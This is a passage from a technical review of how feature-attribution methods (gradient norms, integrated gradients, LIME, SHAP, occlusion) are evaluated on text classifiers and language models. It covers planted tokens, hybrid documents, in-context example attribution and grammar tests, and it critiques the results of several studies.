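| Gradient: L2 norm to L1 norm | LSTM, Toxicity, single token | 0.37 | 0.29 |
| Gradient: L2 norm to mean of signed derivatives | BERT, SST2, single token | 0.99 | 0.41 |
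| Integrated gradients: logit to probability | BERT, Toxicity, single token | 0.70 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients: mask baseline to padding baseline | BERT, IMDB, single token | 0.99 | 0.28 |
| Integrated gradients: zero baseline to unknown-word baseline | LSTM, Toxicity, token in context | 0.95 | 0.71 |
| Integrated gradients: 100 steps to 1,000, using probabilities | BERT, IMDB, token in context | 0.34 | 0.47 |
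| LIME: 100 altered copies to 1,000 | BERT, Toxicity, single token | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| LIME: unknown-word token to mask token | BERT, SST2, token in context | 0.88 | 0.62 |

Whether one uses the L1 or L2 norm rarely matters, but taking the mean of the signed derivatives makes the method work very poorly on BERT, because positive and negative derivatives cancel. Some researchers had preferred the mean because it keeps the sign. Bastings and colleagues think using the mean explains why another group found single planted tokens in SST2 with only 12–13% accuracy.

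Explaining the probability instead of the logit makes little difference to the gradient norm or gradient × input, because the conversion multiplies every token's gradient by the same factor and so preserves the ranking. For integrated gradients, the factor varies along the path, which gives some parts of the path more weight and can change the ranking. Using more integration steps helps only for the token-in-context rules on BERT, and only when the method explains probabilities.

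On BERT, integrated gradients with a zero baseline has the same precision as gradient × input in all nine rows, so averaging along the path does not improve precision. This may be because BERT normalises each token's embedding before the first layer, which largely undoes the path's shrinking of the embeddings towards zero.

LIME's results depend on the replacement token because BERT's fine-tuning data contains the unknown-word token but not the mask token, which is another instance of the validity problem. Deleting words instead of replacing them gives lower precision on average but higher precision in some cases, such as the LSTM on Toxicity's token-in-context task (0.96 against 0.85).

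Bastings and colleagues recommend rerunning the protocol for every new combination of task and network. Andreas Madsen and others, who removed tokens and retrained LSTMs, also concluded in 2021 that a method's performance depends on the task. For BERT, Bastings and colleagues recommend the L2 gradient norm for checking whether a simple combination of tokens determines the label. In a 2022 summary for Google Research, two of them add that developers should repeat the protocol for rules based on syntax or on the overlap between two texts.

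### Are planted tokens like natural cues?

One objection to planted rules is that a method that finds planted tokens may miss natural cues. A planted token such as "zeroa" never appears in real reviews and has no other meaning. Its embedding starts from scratch and encodes only the rule, whereas a natural cue such as "not" appears in many contexts and predicts the label imperfectly.

Bastings and colleagues chose new tokens because a word already in the data might sometimes appear with the wrong label, which would make the network less likely to learn to rely on it. They say developers can use an existing word if the data contains no such counterexamples. To support the realism of the planted rules, they note that classifiers do learn shortcuts from individual words and short phrases, such as negation in tests of logical inference, words for identity groups in toxicity detection and numerical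 ratings in film reviews. They consider context and order representative of what such shortcuts involve, but don't claim to cover every kind.

This defends the rules well but the tokens less well, because natural cues compete with other evidence, whereas the planted ones determine the label on their own.

Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, use ordinary words instead, and they also make the rest of the text useless. They keep each example's label with probability *r* and flip it otherwise, then edit the text to match the new label. A network that ignores the edits has an expected accuracy of at most

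max(*r*, 1 − *r*).

At *r* = 0.5 the limit is 50%, so a network that scores 97% on 1,000 test examples must be using the edits. In the Bastings protocol the network can still use the review's own sentiment, but here that sentiment is unrelated to the label.

For their text experiments, Zhou and colleagues randomly labeled 12,000 beer reviews as positive or negative, then changed every article to "the" in those labeled positive and to "a" in those labeled negative. They trained an LSTM with an attention layer, which gives each word a weight and uses the weights to combine the words' representations. Some researchers treat these weights as attribution scores. The network scored over 97%, but the articles received only 8.6% of the total weight, barely more than their 7.9% share of the words. Their average share of the weight over eleven training runs was 10.3%.

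They then split each review in half. The articles in one half matched the label, and those in the other half were set at random to all "a" or all "the". When the matching articles were in the first half, they received 15.9% of the weight on average, but this varied widely between runs (standard deviation 25.7 points), and one network attended almost only to them. When the matching articles were in the second half, they received 12.0%, and the random ones received about 12.6%.

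This may be partly because the LSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer. In "the beer", the representation of "beer" already contains information about "the", so the network can detect the article by attending to the noun. The attention weight then correctly marks the position the network reads from, but it points the developer to the wrong word.

Zhou and colleagues also tested rationale models, which have one part that selects words and another that classifies the text from those words alone, though it need not use all of them. With the label in every article, these models selected articles almost perfectly, apart from one that tended to pick the first few words of the review. With the label in only one half, they still selected almost only articles, but included some useless ones and missed some useful ones, especially when trained by trial and error (reinforcement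 learning).

The experiments with gradients, LIME and SHAP used only images, so they don't show whether the gradient norm would find ordinary articles in text as reliably as it finds invented tokens in BERT.

### Joining texts with different labels

Another approach joins texts that have different labels, without inventing tokens or editing words. If a newsgroup classifier assigns a mixed document to "electronics", the evidence should lie in the sentences that came from the electronics group. This approach locates the evidence less precisely, because it identifies sentences rather than words.

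Poerner, Roth and Schütze (2018), in *Evaluating neural network explanation methods using hybrid documents and morphosyntactic agreement*, shuffled the sentences of their test documents and joined them in groups of ten to make hybrid documents. A method scores a hit if its top-ranked word comes from an original document with the predicted label. They used Yelp reviews (two classes) and newsgroup posts (twenty classes).

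They also tested the same methods on a grammatical task, with the words in their original order. An LSTM reads a sentence up to the verb and predicts whether the verb is singular or plural. After "the link provided by the editor above", it should predict a singular verb such as "encourages", and a method scores a hit if it ranks the subject, "link", first. The table gives the share of hits for LSTMs trained on each task. For the grammatical task, it includes only cases where the LSTM's prediction was correct.

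| Method | Yelp | Newsgroups | Subject of the verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm (L2) | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.63 |
| Gradient × input | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| Occlusion of one word | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| LRP | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| LIMSSE | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Random | 0.70 | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Last word before the verb | – | – | 0.66 |

LIMSSE is a version of LIME that Poerner and colleagues designed for text. It runs the network on thousands of extracts of one to six words and fits a linear model to the outputs. It is the best method in the table on mixed documents, but on the grammatical task it does no better than always choosing the last word, since an extract of six words can't include both a verb and a subject further back than that. Occlusion, by contrast, ties with LRP for first place on the grammatical task but barely beats chance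 on Yelp, where cues may be redundant.

The gradient norm does no better than chance on the mixed documents. Poerner and colleagues think this is because it can't distinguish evidence for a label from evidence against it. In a document that mixes praise and complaints, a strong complaint has a large gradient even when the prediction is "positive". In the Bastings tests, the planted tokens decide the label, so there is much less strong evidence against it. This may be one reason the norm can do so well there, although the networks also differ.

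The answers in these tests are only approximately right. A positive review may contain a complaint, and in "few if any events in history", "few" is as good a sign of a plural verb as "events". Poerner and colleagues accept that absolute scores are unreliable for this reason, but argue that comparisons between methods remain valid.

Mariotti, Arias-Duart and colleagues (2024), in *TextFocus*, evaluate attributions using all the scores instead of only the top-scoring word. They build "mosaics" of two or four texts, half from the target class, using only texts that the network classifies correctly on their own. Positive scores should fall on texts from the target class and negative scores on the others. TextFocus is the share of the total absolute score, adjusted for text length, that falls in the right place. If the target text has scores of +3 and −1 and an equally long text from another class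 has +1 and −3, the result is (3 + 3)/8 = 0.75. On SST2, integrated gradients averaged 0.91 for a trained network and 0.51 for one with random weights, as expected if the measure works.

The networks were versions of DistilBERT, a smaller relative of BERT.

| Method | SST2 | IMDB | Emotion in tweets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.918 | 0.830 | 0.943 |
| LIME | 0.902 | 0.852 | 0.845 |
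| Four other methods | about 0.5 | about 0.5 | about 0.5 |

The other four methods were the gradient, gradient × input, DeepLIFT and Gradient SHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients at noisy points between the baseline and the input. Integrated gradients did best overall, whereas in the BERT tests it came third of four, well behind the gradient norm.

The two studies conflict less than this suggests. Mariotti and colleagues never tried the norm. They averaged the signed derivatives, which also failed in the planted-token tests. TextFocus would be a poor test of the norm anyway, because a norm is never negative and so can't get credit on texts from the other classes. The baselines for integrated gradients also differed. The method did best in TextFocus with the unknown-word token as its baseline, which Bastings and colleagues tried on the LSTM but not on BERT. Both studies found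 that LIME works fairly well and gradient × input works badly on networks of this kind.

LIME's good results did not carry over to a harder task. *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (Schoenegger, Xia and Roth, 2024) tested three networks that detect machine-written text on documents that mixed sentences by people with sentences by ChatGPT. SHAP ranked a word from the right source first 69.2% of the time and LIME 54.6%, below the 56.5% for random scores. But in ordinary documents, removing fewer than ten of LIME's top-ranked words reduced the detectors' accuracy slightly faster than removing as many of SHAP's.

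Mixed documents are a doubtful test for such detectors. Schoenegger and colleagues noticed that replacing words at random makes a text look more human to the detectors, probably because it becomes less coherent. Shuffling sentences also damages coherence, so a detector might label a mixed document "human" because its sentences fit together poorly. In that case, no single sentence would contain the evidence for the label.

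### Cues that are missing

So far the methods have had to find evidence present in the text. A network may also react to something missing, such as praise that a reviewer would normally include. In experiments on images, Zhou and colleagues found that methods often detected the presence of a watermark better than its absence.

*Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (Xie and Al-Moubayed, October 2026) found a similar difference inside a language model. They applied SHAP to internal features of GPT-2 Small rather than to words. They extracted 32,768 features from one layer with a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features. They then trained a simple classifier to predict sentiment from these features and used SHAP to score how much each one contributed to the prediction.

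They then edited sentences, either adding a clause with a clear sentiment to a neutral sentence or deleting the only sentiment word. The features whose activity changed counted as the correct answers. A method's score is the probability that it ranks a changed feature above an unchanged one, so chance is 0.5. SHAP scored 0.792 for insertions and 0.520 for deletions.

In 77% of cases, the deletions did shift the model's next-word preference between "wonderful" and "awful" in the expected direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed suggest that a deletion spreads small changes over many features, each too small to detect. The way SHAP scores features may also offer a simpler explanation. It compares a feature's activity with a typical level, so a feature that becomes inactive after a deletion may look like any other feature that is usually inactive.

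The experiment can't rank the methods, because SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient × input reduce to the same formula for a linear classifier. They did differ with a small non-linear classifier, where their rankings correlated with each other at 0.42 to 0.80 but with the measured effect of changing each feature at below 0.3. The methods therefore matched one another much better than they matched the measured effects, although Kamp and colleagues had suggested that an explanation far from the others is more likely to be wrong.

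## Finding the decisive part of a prompt

The networks in the previous tests learned their rule during training, so the methods only had to find the words that triggered it. With in-context learning, a large language model instead picks up the rule from the worked examples in its prompt, and its weights stay the same. A developer may then want to know which example showed the model the rule.

Ye and colleagues designed tests to answer this question in a study first released in December 2024 and revised in 2025. One prompt for their Add-or-Multiply task contains ten examples. Nine change the number after a word from 2 to 4, as when "saw, 2" becomes "saw, 4", which fits both adding 2 and doubling. The remaining example turns "which, 1" into "which, 3", which fits only adding 2. The prompt ends with "I, 3", so a model that has used the decisive example should answer "I, 5", while a model that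 doubles would answer "I, 6".

Cognitive scientists use similar puzzles, without the decisive example, to see which rule a learner adopts.

### Six tasks and six models

Five of the tasks set two rules against each other. The table gives one case of each.

| Task | The two rules | Example that fits both | Decisive input | Final question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-Distinct | Give the third letter, or give the odd one out | "aaba" gives "b" | "kikk" | "ooop" |
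| Add-or-Multiply | Add two letters, or double the number of letters | "aa" gives "aaaa" | "vvv" | "i" |
| Verb-Object | "True" if the verb is "like", or if the object is a city | "like" with a city gives "True" | "like" with an animal | "love" with a city |
| Tense-Article | "True" if the verb ends in "-ing", or if the first word is "The" | "The" with "-ing" gives "True" | "A" with "-ing" | "The" with a past tense |
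| Pos-Title | "True" if there is an adjective, or if the sentence is in title case | Title case with an adjective gives "True" | An adjective without title case | Title case without an adjective |

The sixth task, Associative-Recall, has no competing rules. The prompt lists pairs such as "they" and 6, and the model has to repeat the number paired with one of the listed words. The decisive example is the pair that contains that word.

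The six models were Llama-2 with 7 and 13 billion parameters, Gemma-2 with 2, 9 and 27 billion, and Mistral with 7 billion. Where two rules competed, each was correct in half the questions, and the decisive example could appear anywhere in the prompt. Ye and colleagues used prompts with 10, 50 or 100 examples.

They fine-tuned each model separately on each task, using 1,200 prompts that shared no words with the test prompts. They did not fine-tune the largest Gemma-2 on Associative-Recall, because it already did well on that task. With ten or more examples in the prompt, the models answered at least 94.8% of questions correctly on every task, except for the 9-billion-parameter Gemma-2, which reached 85.5% on Linear-or-Distinct. Without any examples, they did no better than chance. The models therefore needed the examples in the prompt, although this doesn't prove that they needed the decisive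 one in particular.

### Scoring a whole example

Occlusion hides an entire example, both input and output, by blocking the model's attention to it in every layer. The other examples keep their positions, and the method needs no blank token to replace the hidden example. For the gradient methods, Ye and colleagues found the same overall pattern whether they ranked the examples by total score or by highest token score.

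For occlusion, the gradient norm (here the L1 norm) and gradient × input, they report contrastive attributions. A contrastive attribution explains why the model gave one answer rather than a named alternative, which in these tasks is the answer that the other rule would give. For occlusion, the score of an example is

(fall in the probability of the right answer) − (fall in the probability of the alternative),

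where both falls are the result of hiding the example. Suppose the model gives "I, 5" a probability of 0.98 and "I, 6" a probability of 0.02. If hiding the decisive example changes these to 0.60 and 0.40, the score is 0.38 − (−0.38) = 0.76. If hiding it changes nothing, the score is 0.

Integrated gradients was applied only to the probability of the right answer, with a baseline of zeros. Using the probability may have put the method at a disadvantage, since its precision was lower with the probability than with the logit in one of the planted-token tests on BERT.

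Ye and colleagues compare these methods with three simpler ones. One adds up the model's attention weights on each example. Another picks the example with the smallest edit distance, which needs the fewest character changes to become the final question and its answer. The third, called self-answer, gives the model the numbered examples and the correct answer and prompts it to name the most helpful example.

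### Results by task

Occlusion did best overall, in both top-1 and top-2 accuracy, but the design favours it. Ye and colleagues define the decisive example as the one whose removal makes the rule ambiguous, and occlusion works by removing examples. They acknowledge this and treat occlusion's success mainly as a check that the tasks work as intended. Occlusion also needs a separate run of the model for every example in the prompt.

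Among the gradient methods, the gradient norm did best on most tasks, especially in top-2 accuracy. Integrated gradients did worst on all six. The gradient norm had also led in the planted-token tests on BERT.

Ye and colleagues suggest that the path integrated gradients follows may not suit prompts. For a single word such as "excellent", the points between zero and the full embedding might correspond to weaker words such as "decent" or "good". A half-strength version of a whole prompt has no such interpretation and may no longer describe the same task, so the gradients along the path may explain something else. The researchers didn't test this directly, but on the smallest Gemma-2 they found that starting from padding tokens, which normally fill unused space, gave lower accuracy than starting from zeros on every task. These models don't have the mask token that worked best as a baseline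 for BERT.

Gradient × input did no better than the gradient norm, perhaps because multiplying by the embedding gives more weight to tokens with large embeddings. The size of an embedding mostly reflects general properties of the word, such as its frequency. Ye and colleagues point out that these properties are irrelevant when the examples consist of letters, numbers and random words.

Attention weights mostly failed. Edit distance did better, although the gradient norm often beat it. Associative-Recall is easy for edit distance because the final question and its answer exactly repeat the decisive pair. Some attribution methods frequently failed even on this task.

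Every approach had trouble with Verb-Object, Tense-Article and Pos-Title. The table of tasks suggests a reason that Ye and colleagues don't discuss. In Verb-Object, the question combines "love" with a city and the decisive example combines "like" with an animal, so they share neither the verb nor the type of object. Each ambiguous example shares one of these with the question. The same pattern holds in the cases shown for Tense-Article and Pos-Title. If a model's output responds most strongly to examples that resemble the question, gradients will highlight the ambiguous ones. They would then accurately reflect what the output is sensitive to but miss the example that settled the rule.

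### Model size, prompt length and position

Gradient methods tended to do worse on larger models, while self-answer did better, especially on Linear-or-Distinct and Associative-Recall. A developer who validated the gradient norm on a small model could therefore be misled about a larger one from the same family. But with self-answer, the model already has the correct answer when it names an example, so it may name one that justifies the answer well rather than the one it originally used.

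Longer prompts had the opposite effect. On the smallest Gemma-2 model, the gradient methods kept their accuracy or improved as the number of examples rose from 10 to 100, even though the chance level for top-2 accuracy fell from 20% to 2%. Self-answer became consistently worse. Therefore, no single approach was best for a large model with a long prompt.

Accuracy also depended on the decisive example's position in the prompt. Occlusion and the gradient norm did better in Verb-Object when the example came near the beginning, while integrated gradients did better in Associative-Recall when it came near the end. Every attribution method except gradient × input favoured examples at the beginning or end on some tasks. Language models are known to give extra weight to the beginning and end of a long input, so some of this preference may be faithful.

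### Why occlusion misses

Occlusion should have scored close to 100% if the models always needed the decisive example. To find out why it didn't, Ye and colleagues removed that example and checked which rule the smallest Gemma-2 followed. In some tasks, it nearly always defaulted to the same rule. If that rule is correct, removing the decisive example doesn't change the answer, so occlusion detects no effect.

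| Task | Accuracy without the decisive example, by correct rule (%) | Occlusion top-1 (%) | Occlusion top-2 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-or-Distinct | Fixed position 98.0, odd one out 0.5 | 56.0 | 58.2 |
| Add-or-Multiply | Doubling 34.5, adding 65.5 | 92.2 | 93.1 |
| Verb-Object | Verb 100.0, object 0.0 | 50.3 | 56.1 |
| Tense-Article | Tense 98.0, article 2.0 | 50.0 | 52.5 |
| Pos-Title | Adjective 68.5, title case 31.5 | 51.1 | 59.0 |

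Verb-Object fits the explanation well. Without the decisive example, the model always followed the verb, so it was right on every question where the verb rule was correct and wrong on all the others. Occlusion could detect the decisive example only on the questions the model got wrong without it, which were half of the total, and its top-1 accuracy was 50.3%. On Add-or-Multiply, where the model has a weaker default, occlusion reached 92.2%.

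Pos-Title's default is about as weak as Add-or-Multiply's, yet occlusion reached only 51.1% on Pos-Title. So the strength of the default, as Ye and colleagues measured it, can't explain the scores by itself.

A short calculation shows what is missing. Without the decisive example, a prompt looks much the same whichever rule is correct, so the model will be wrong about half the time regardless of its default. This is why the two accuracies in each row add up to about 100%. Suppose that occlusion finds the decisive example whenever its removal changes the answer, and guesses among the ten examples otherwise. Its expected accuracy is then

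top-1: 50% + 50% × 10% = 55%

top-2: 50% + 50% × 20% = 60%

for every task, whether the default is strong or weak. Four of the five tasks come fairly close to these figures, including Pos-Title. Add-or-Multiply is the exception.

Occlusion may do better on Add-or-Multiply because it measures probabilities, which can change even when the answer stays the same. A model that follows the adding rule on 65.5% of prompts might be uncertain on every prompt. Removing the decisive example would then lower the probability of the right answer every time, and occlusion would detect the drop. But the model might instead be certain on each prompt and apply different rules to different prompts, in which case occlusion would miss the decisive example about half the time. The first possibility would explain the result on Add-or-Multiply and the second the result on Pos-Title. Ye and colleagues report only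 how often the answers were correct, not the model's probabilities, so their results can't confirm this.

When the default rule is correct, the model may not have used the decisive example, in which case a low score for it would be faithful.

### A pilot that gave different results

In March 2024, nine months before the main study, the same team published a smaller pilot in Japanese, *文脈内学習における文脈内事例の寄与度推定* (葉 [Ye], 栗林 [Kuribayashi] et al., 2024). It tested the two Llama-2 models without fine-tuning them, on a task that resembled Linear-or-Distinct and had only three examples per prompt. After "babbb" gives "a" and "abaaa" gives "b", the rule could be to name the odd letter out or to name the second letter. The third example, "bbebb", shows which rule is correct.

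In the pilot, the plain gradient norm found the decisive example more than 80% of the time, compared with a chance level of 33%. The other five methods, including occlusion, stayed near chance. Occlusion ranked first in the main study, and the size of the piece removed probably explains part of the difference. In the pilot, occlusion replaced one letter at a time with zeros and added up the effects. Blanking one "b" in "bbebb" leaves enough of the pattern for a model to recognise the rule, so every letter can get a low score even if the whole example is essential. Occlusion has the same redundancy problem with an OR rule.

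The pilot also casts doubt on the gradient norm's success. The models answered only about 66% of the questions correctly, and they still answered 47% to 49% correctly without the decisive example. If they guessed between the two rules whenever they hadn't worked out the right one, about half of their correct answers were lucky guesses. Yet the gradient norm picked the decisive example for more than 80% of the correct answers. It may have picked this example because it stands out, for instance by breaking the pattern, whether or not the model used the example to choose the rule.

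The contrastive version of the gradient norm failed completely on the larger Llama-2, where it ranked the first example highest in every prompt. This is surprising in light of the main study, where a contrastive gradient norm was the best of the gradient methods. The pilot took the gradient of the difference between two logits, and the main study used the difference between two probabilities. When the two answers share almost all the probability, these are related by

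gradient of (p₁ − p₂) = 2p₁p₂ × gradient of (logit₁ − logit₂).

The factor 2p₁p₂ is the same for every token, so both versions rank the examples in the same order. The difference between the two studies must therefore come mainly from the models, the fine-tuning or the prompts.

The models also differed in which rule they followed by default. Without the decisive example, the smaller Llama-2 followed the odd-one-out rule on 300 of the 600 questions and the position rule on 266. The larger Llama-2 followed the odd-one-out rule on 282 and the position rule on 300. On the similar task in the main study, the fine-tuned Gemma-2 followed the position rule almost every time. Whether a model has a strong default therefore seems to depend more on the model or its fine-tuning than on the puzzle.

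### When the model reasons before it answers

Current language models often write out their reasoning before answering. Ye and colleagues tested this setting with an instruction-tuned version of the largest Gemma-2 model, using Add-or-Multiply prompts with ten examples each. They attributed only the final answer, so both the examples and the model's own reasoning could receive attribution scores.

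| Method | Top-1 (%) | Top-2 (%) | Share of attribution on the reasoning (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 11.3 | 17.4 | 82.1 |
| Gradient norm | 12.4 | 37.6 | 35.4 |
| Gradient × input | 14.9 | 29.8 | 23.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 8.9 | 22.7 | 42.9 |
| Chance | 10 | 20 | – |

All the methods did worse than they had without the reasoning, and occlusion fell to about chance. Ye and colleagues say that the gradient norm was still the best method, which is true for top-2 accuracy but not for top-1.

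Occlusion's result may still be correct. Once the model has written that the rule is to add 2, it can calculate the answer from that sentence, so hiding the example no longer matters. The example would have had its effect earlier, while the model was writing the reasoning. To trace that effect, a developer would have to attribute the sentence that states the rule to the examples, and then attribute the answer to that sentence. A single set of scores for the final answer leaves out the first step.

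### Distractors in front of the evidence

A prompt can also contain the answer, surrounded by irrelevant text. In April 2026, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues tested this case in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* with 2,000 prompts. Each began with a passage from a story, followed by a science passage containing the answer and then a question. In their example, a woman returns to her village after a winter storm, the next sentence says that photosynthesis mostly occurs in leaves, and the question asks where photosynthesis takes place. A faithful method should attribute the answer "leaves" to the science passage.

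GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the tokens needed to answer each question, and a token counted as correct only if both models marked it. The score is the share of attribution on these tokens minus the share on the story. The table shows some of the ten methods compared.

| Method | Qwen2.5 3B | GPT-J 6B | Phi-3 14B | Llama-3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention rollout | −0.41 | −0.44 | −0.52 | −0.39 |
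| Integrated gradients | −0.31 | −0.34 | −0.41 | −0.28 |
| ContextCite | −0.14 | −0.12 | −0.18 | −0.09 |
| ReAgent | 3.50 | 3.60 | 3.35 | 3.78 |
| HETA | 4.65 | 4.80 | 4.25 | 5.10 |

Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all the layers. ContextCite removes parts of the prompt at random and fits a simple model to the results, much as LIME does. ReAgent is an earlier method for models that generate text. HETA, which Pramanik and colleagues developed and were promoting, combines attention, the curvature of the output and the effect of masking each token. It came first in all their main comparisons.

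They conclude that gradient and attention methods can't pick out the relevant tokens when there are distractors. The negative scores are weaker evidence for this than they appear, because zero isn't the chance level. Only the marked tokens count in the method's favour, but the whole story counts against it. If both passages have 20 tokens and three are marked, a method that gives every token the same score gets

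3/40 − 20/40 = −0.425.

Integrated gradients might therefore have done slightly better than an even spread on some of the models, depending on the lengths of the passages.

The positive scores are harder to interpret. Pramanik and colleagues state that the attributions over the two passages add up to 1, and HETA never gives a token a negative attribution. HETA's score therefore can't exceed 1 under their definition, yet it reaches 5.10. They must have calculated the scores in some other way, so the size of HETA's lead has no clear meaning.

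The order of the passages is also a problem, because the story always comes first. A method that favours the beginning of a prompt will do badly, and one that favours text close to the question will do well, regardless of which text the model used. Ye and colleagues found both kinds of preference. Swapping the passages in half of the prompts would have distinguished these preferences from success at finding the evidence.

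One result from Pramanik and colleagues agrees with the main study by Ye and colleagues. The masking part of HETA, a form of occlusion, scored 2.74 on GPT-J when used alone, far above integrated gradients and attention rollout. But the ranking of methods still depended on the test. In a different GPT-J test, which altered tokens according to their scores and measured the change in output, integrated gradients did better than ReAgent, 1.87 to 1.68.

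A model may also be able to answer the science questions without using the passage. For example, it may have learned in training that photosynthesis happens in leaves. A faithful method would then not highlight the passage, even if the model's answer was right. Ye and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial rules.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026) study this problem directly in *Disentangling In-Weight and In-Context Learning for Contributive Attribution*. They pair 1,987 multiple-choice questions about cybersecurity with mixed context to test whether attribution methods can separate what a model learned in training from what it takes from the prompt. Their results, presented as work in progress, suggest that the methods can't. On one of three new measures, the scores were close to random, and on another, the model's existing knowledge shifted the attribution.

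Ye and colleagues and Pramanik and colleagues explained only language models from 2024 or earlier. Gradient methods were less accurate on larger models in the main study by Ye and colleagues, and written reasoning made every method less accurate, so the methods could well be less accurate on current models.

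## Grammar compared with stored knowledge in language models

Serrano (2024), in *Experiment Design for Hypotheses About How NLP Models Work*, tested two attribution methods on two kinds of knowledge that language models learn in training, English grammar and facts about the world. The same three models chose between a singular and a plural verb in the grammar test and named the protagonist of a book in the factual test. One method, the gradient norm, did better than random order on grammar in two of the models but worse on books in all three.

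### Agreement as an answer key

The agreement test by Poerner and colleagues, described earlier, uses grammar to determine which word an attribution method should rank first. For example, in "Several of the apples picked from the tree in the backyard are overripe", the verb agrees with "apples" rather than with the closer nouns "tree" and "backyard". Their results also varied with the network. The gradient norm did worse on three related networks than on the LSTM. On those three, it ranked the subject first in only 19% to 48% of cases, while LRP did so in 90% or 91%.

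Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, extended the test to larger models and to pronouns, whose gender should match that of a person mentioned earlier. They trained an LSTM, a QRNN (a relative of the LSTM) and a 16-layer transformer on Wikipedia text. They replaced each model's final layer with one that predicts only singular or plural, or only masculine or feminine, so that an attribution would not have to explain both the grammatical form of the next word and the choice of word. For example, after "At the polling station people", "people" makes a plural verb likely, while "polling station" makes "vote" more likely than "sing".

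An attribution passes if the highest-scoring noun that matches the model's prediction outranks the highest-scoring noun that doesn't. Random scores would pass about half the time. The table shows how often attributions from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad pass. SmoothGrad averages the gradient over 30 copies of the input with random noise added.

| Network and method | Verbs, newspaper text | Verbs, template sentences | Pronouns, natural documents | Pronouns, template sentences |
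|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM: SmoothGrad | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| LSTM: integrated gradients | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.88 |
| QRNN: SmoothGrad | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| QRNN: integrated gradients | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Transformer: SmoothGrad | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| Transformer: integrated gradients | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.81 |

On the LSTM, integrated gradients does better on verbs in newspaper text, but SmoothGrad does better on template sentences that test the same rule. On the transformer, SmoothGrad does better on all four test sets. Plain gradient × input passes between 24% and 78% of the time, depending on the network and test set.

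Ding and Koehn also swapped nouns without changing the grammar, for example changing "The nun bought the son a gift because" to "The woman bought the boy a gift because", to check whether the scores stayed the same. For the LSTM on the verb templates, SmoothGrad's scores before and after a swap correlated at only about 0.49, compared with about 0.7 for integrated gradients, although SmoothGrad had passed the first test more often. A low correlation doesn't prove that the attribution method is at fault, because the network may process "nun" and "woman" differently.

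The answer key is also not entirely certain. After "The fact that this happened two years ago and there was a recovery", a small transformer correctly predicted a singular verb, but every method gave its highest score to "recovery" rather than to the subject, "fact". Ding and Koehn count any singular noun as correct here. If only the subject counted, all the methods would be marked wrong, even if the network had relied on "recovery".

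### From verbs to protagonists

Serrano used versions of Llama 2, Mistral and OLMo with about 7 billion parameters each. The two methods were the gradient norm (L1) and gradient × input, which both need little enough compute to run on many sentences.

The score is the share of preceding tokens that must be checked, in order of attribution, to reach the first real evidence. If ten tokens precede the verb and the first evidence token ranks third, the score is 0.3. Lower scores are better. A random order averages 0.55 when one of the ten tokens is evidence, but about 0.28 when three are. Book titles usually contain several tokens, so random order scores lower on books, and each method should be compared with random order on the same test.

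For grammar, Serrano first used sentences from BLiMP, a benchmark of sentence pairs that differ in one grammatical detail. These pairs isolate the rule being tested, but many of the sentences are odd, such as "A niece of most senators hasn't descended most slopes". An explanation of how a model handles them might not apply to ordinary text.

Serrano therefore had each model write its own sentences, asking for examples where agreement mistakes were likely. From these, Serrano selected at least 100 grammatical sentences per model that contained a distracting noun, and marked the evidence by hand. The evidence was whatever fixed the verb as singular or plural, including the subject, some quantifiers such as "several", and earlier verbs such as "were". Both grammar tests used contrastive attributions, with the other form of the verb as the alternative.

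For the book test, the models wrote sentences such as "The main character of The Wonderful Wizard of Oz is Dorothy". Serrano kept only correct pairs of book and protagonist and used each book only once per model. The title was the evidence, and the attribution explained the prediction of the first token of the protagonist's name.

The table also gives perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 20 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 20 equally likely tokens at each step.

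| Model and test | Perplexity | Gradient norm | Gradient × input | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2: benchmark grammar | 176 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Llama 2: model-written grammar | 26 | 0.34 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Llama 2: books | 17 | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| Mistral: benchmark grammar | 946 | 0.32 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Mistral: model-written grammar | 43 | 0.21 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| Mistral: books | 37 | 0.26 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
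| OLMo: benchmark grammar | 515 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| OLMo: model-written grammar | 43 | 0.52 | 0.43 | 0.41 |
| OLMo: books | 38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | 0.24 |

Replacing the benchmark sentences with model-written ones cut perplexity about 7-fold for Llama 2, 22-fold for Mistral and 12-fold for OLMo. Serrano's recommendations stayed the same: the gradient norm for Llama 2 and Mistral, and neither method for OLMo. The result is clear for Mistral, but for Llama 2 the norm's lead over gradient × input shrank from 0.19 to 0.01, so a developer who used only the model-written sentences would have had little reason to prefer it. The oddness of the benchmark sentences may therefore affect the results more than the unchanged recommendations suggest.

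The recommendation for books differed from the one for grammar. On Mistral's sentences about books, someone following the gradient norm would check an average of 7.2 tokens before reaching part of the title, compared with 4.1 in random order. An uninformative method would match random order, so the norm must systematically rank other tokens above the title. Gradient × input did better than the norm on books in all three models, but at best it roughly matched random order.

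### What else changed between the two tests

Perplexity can't explain the difference, since it was similar for the model-written grammar sentences and the sentences about books. But the two tests differed in more than the kind of knowledge.

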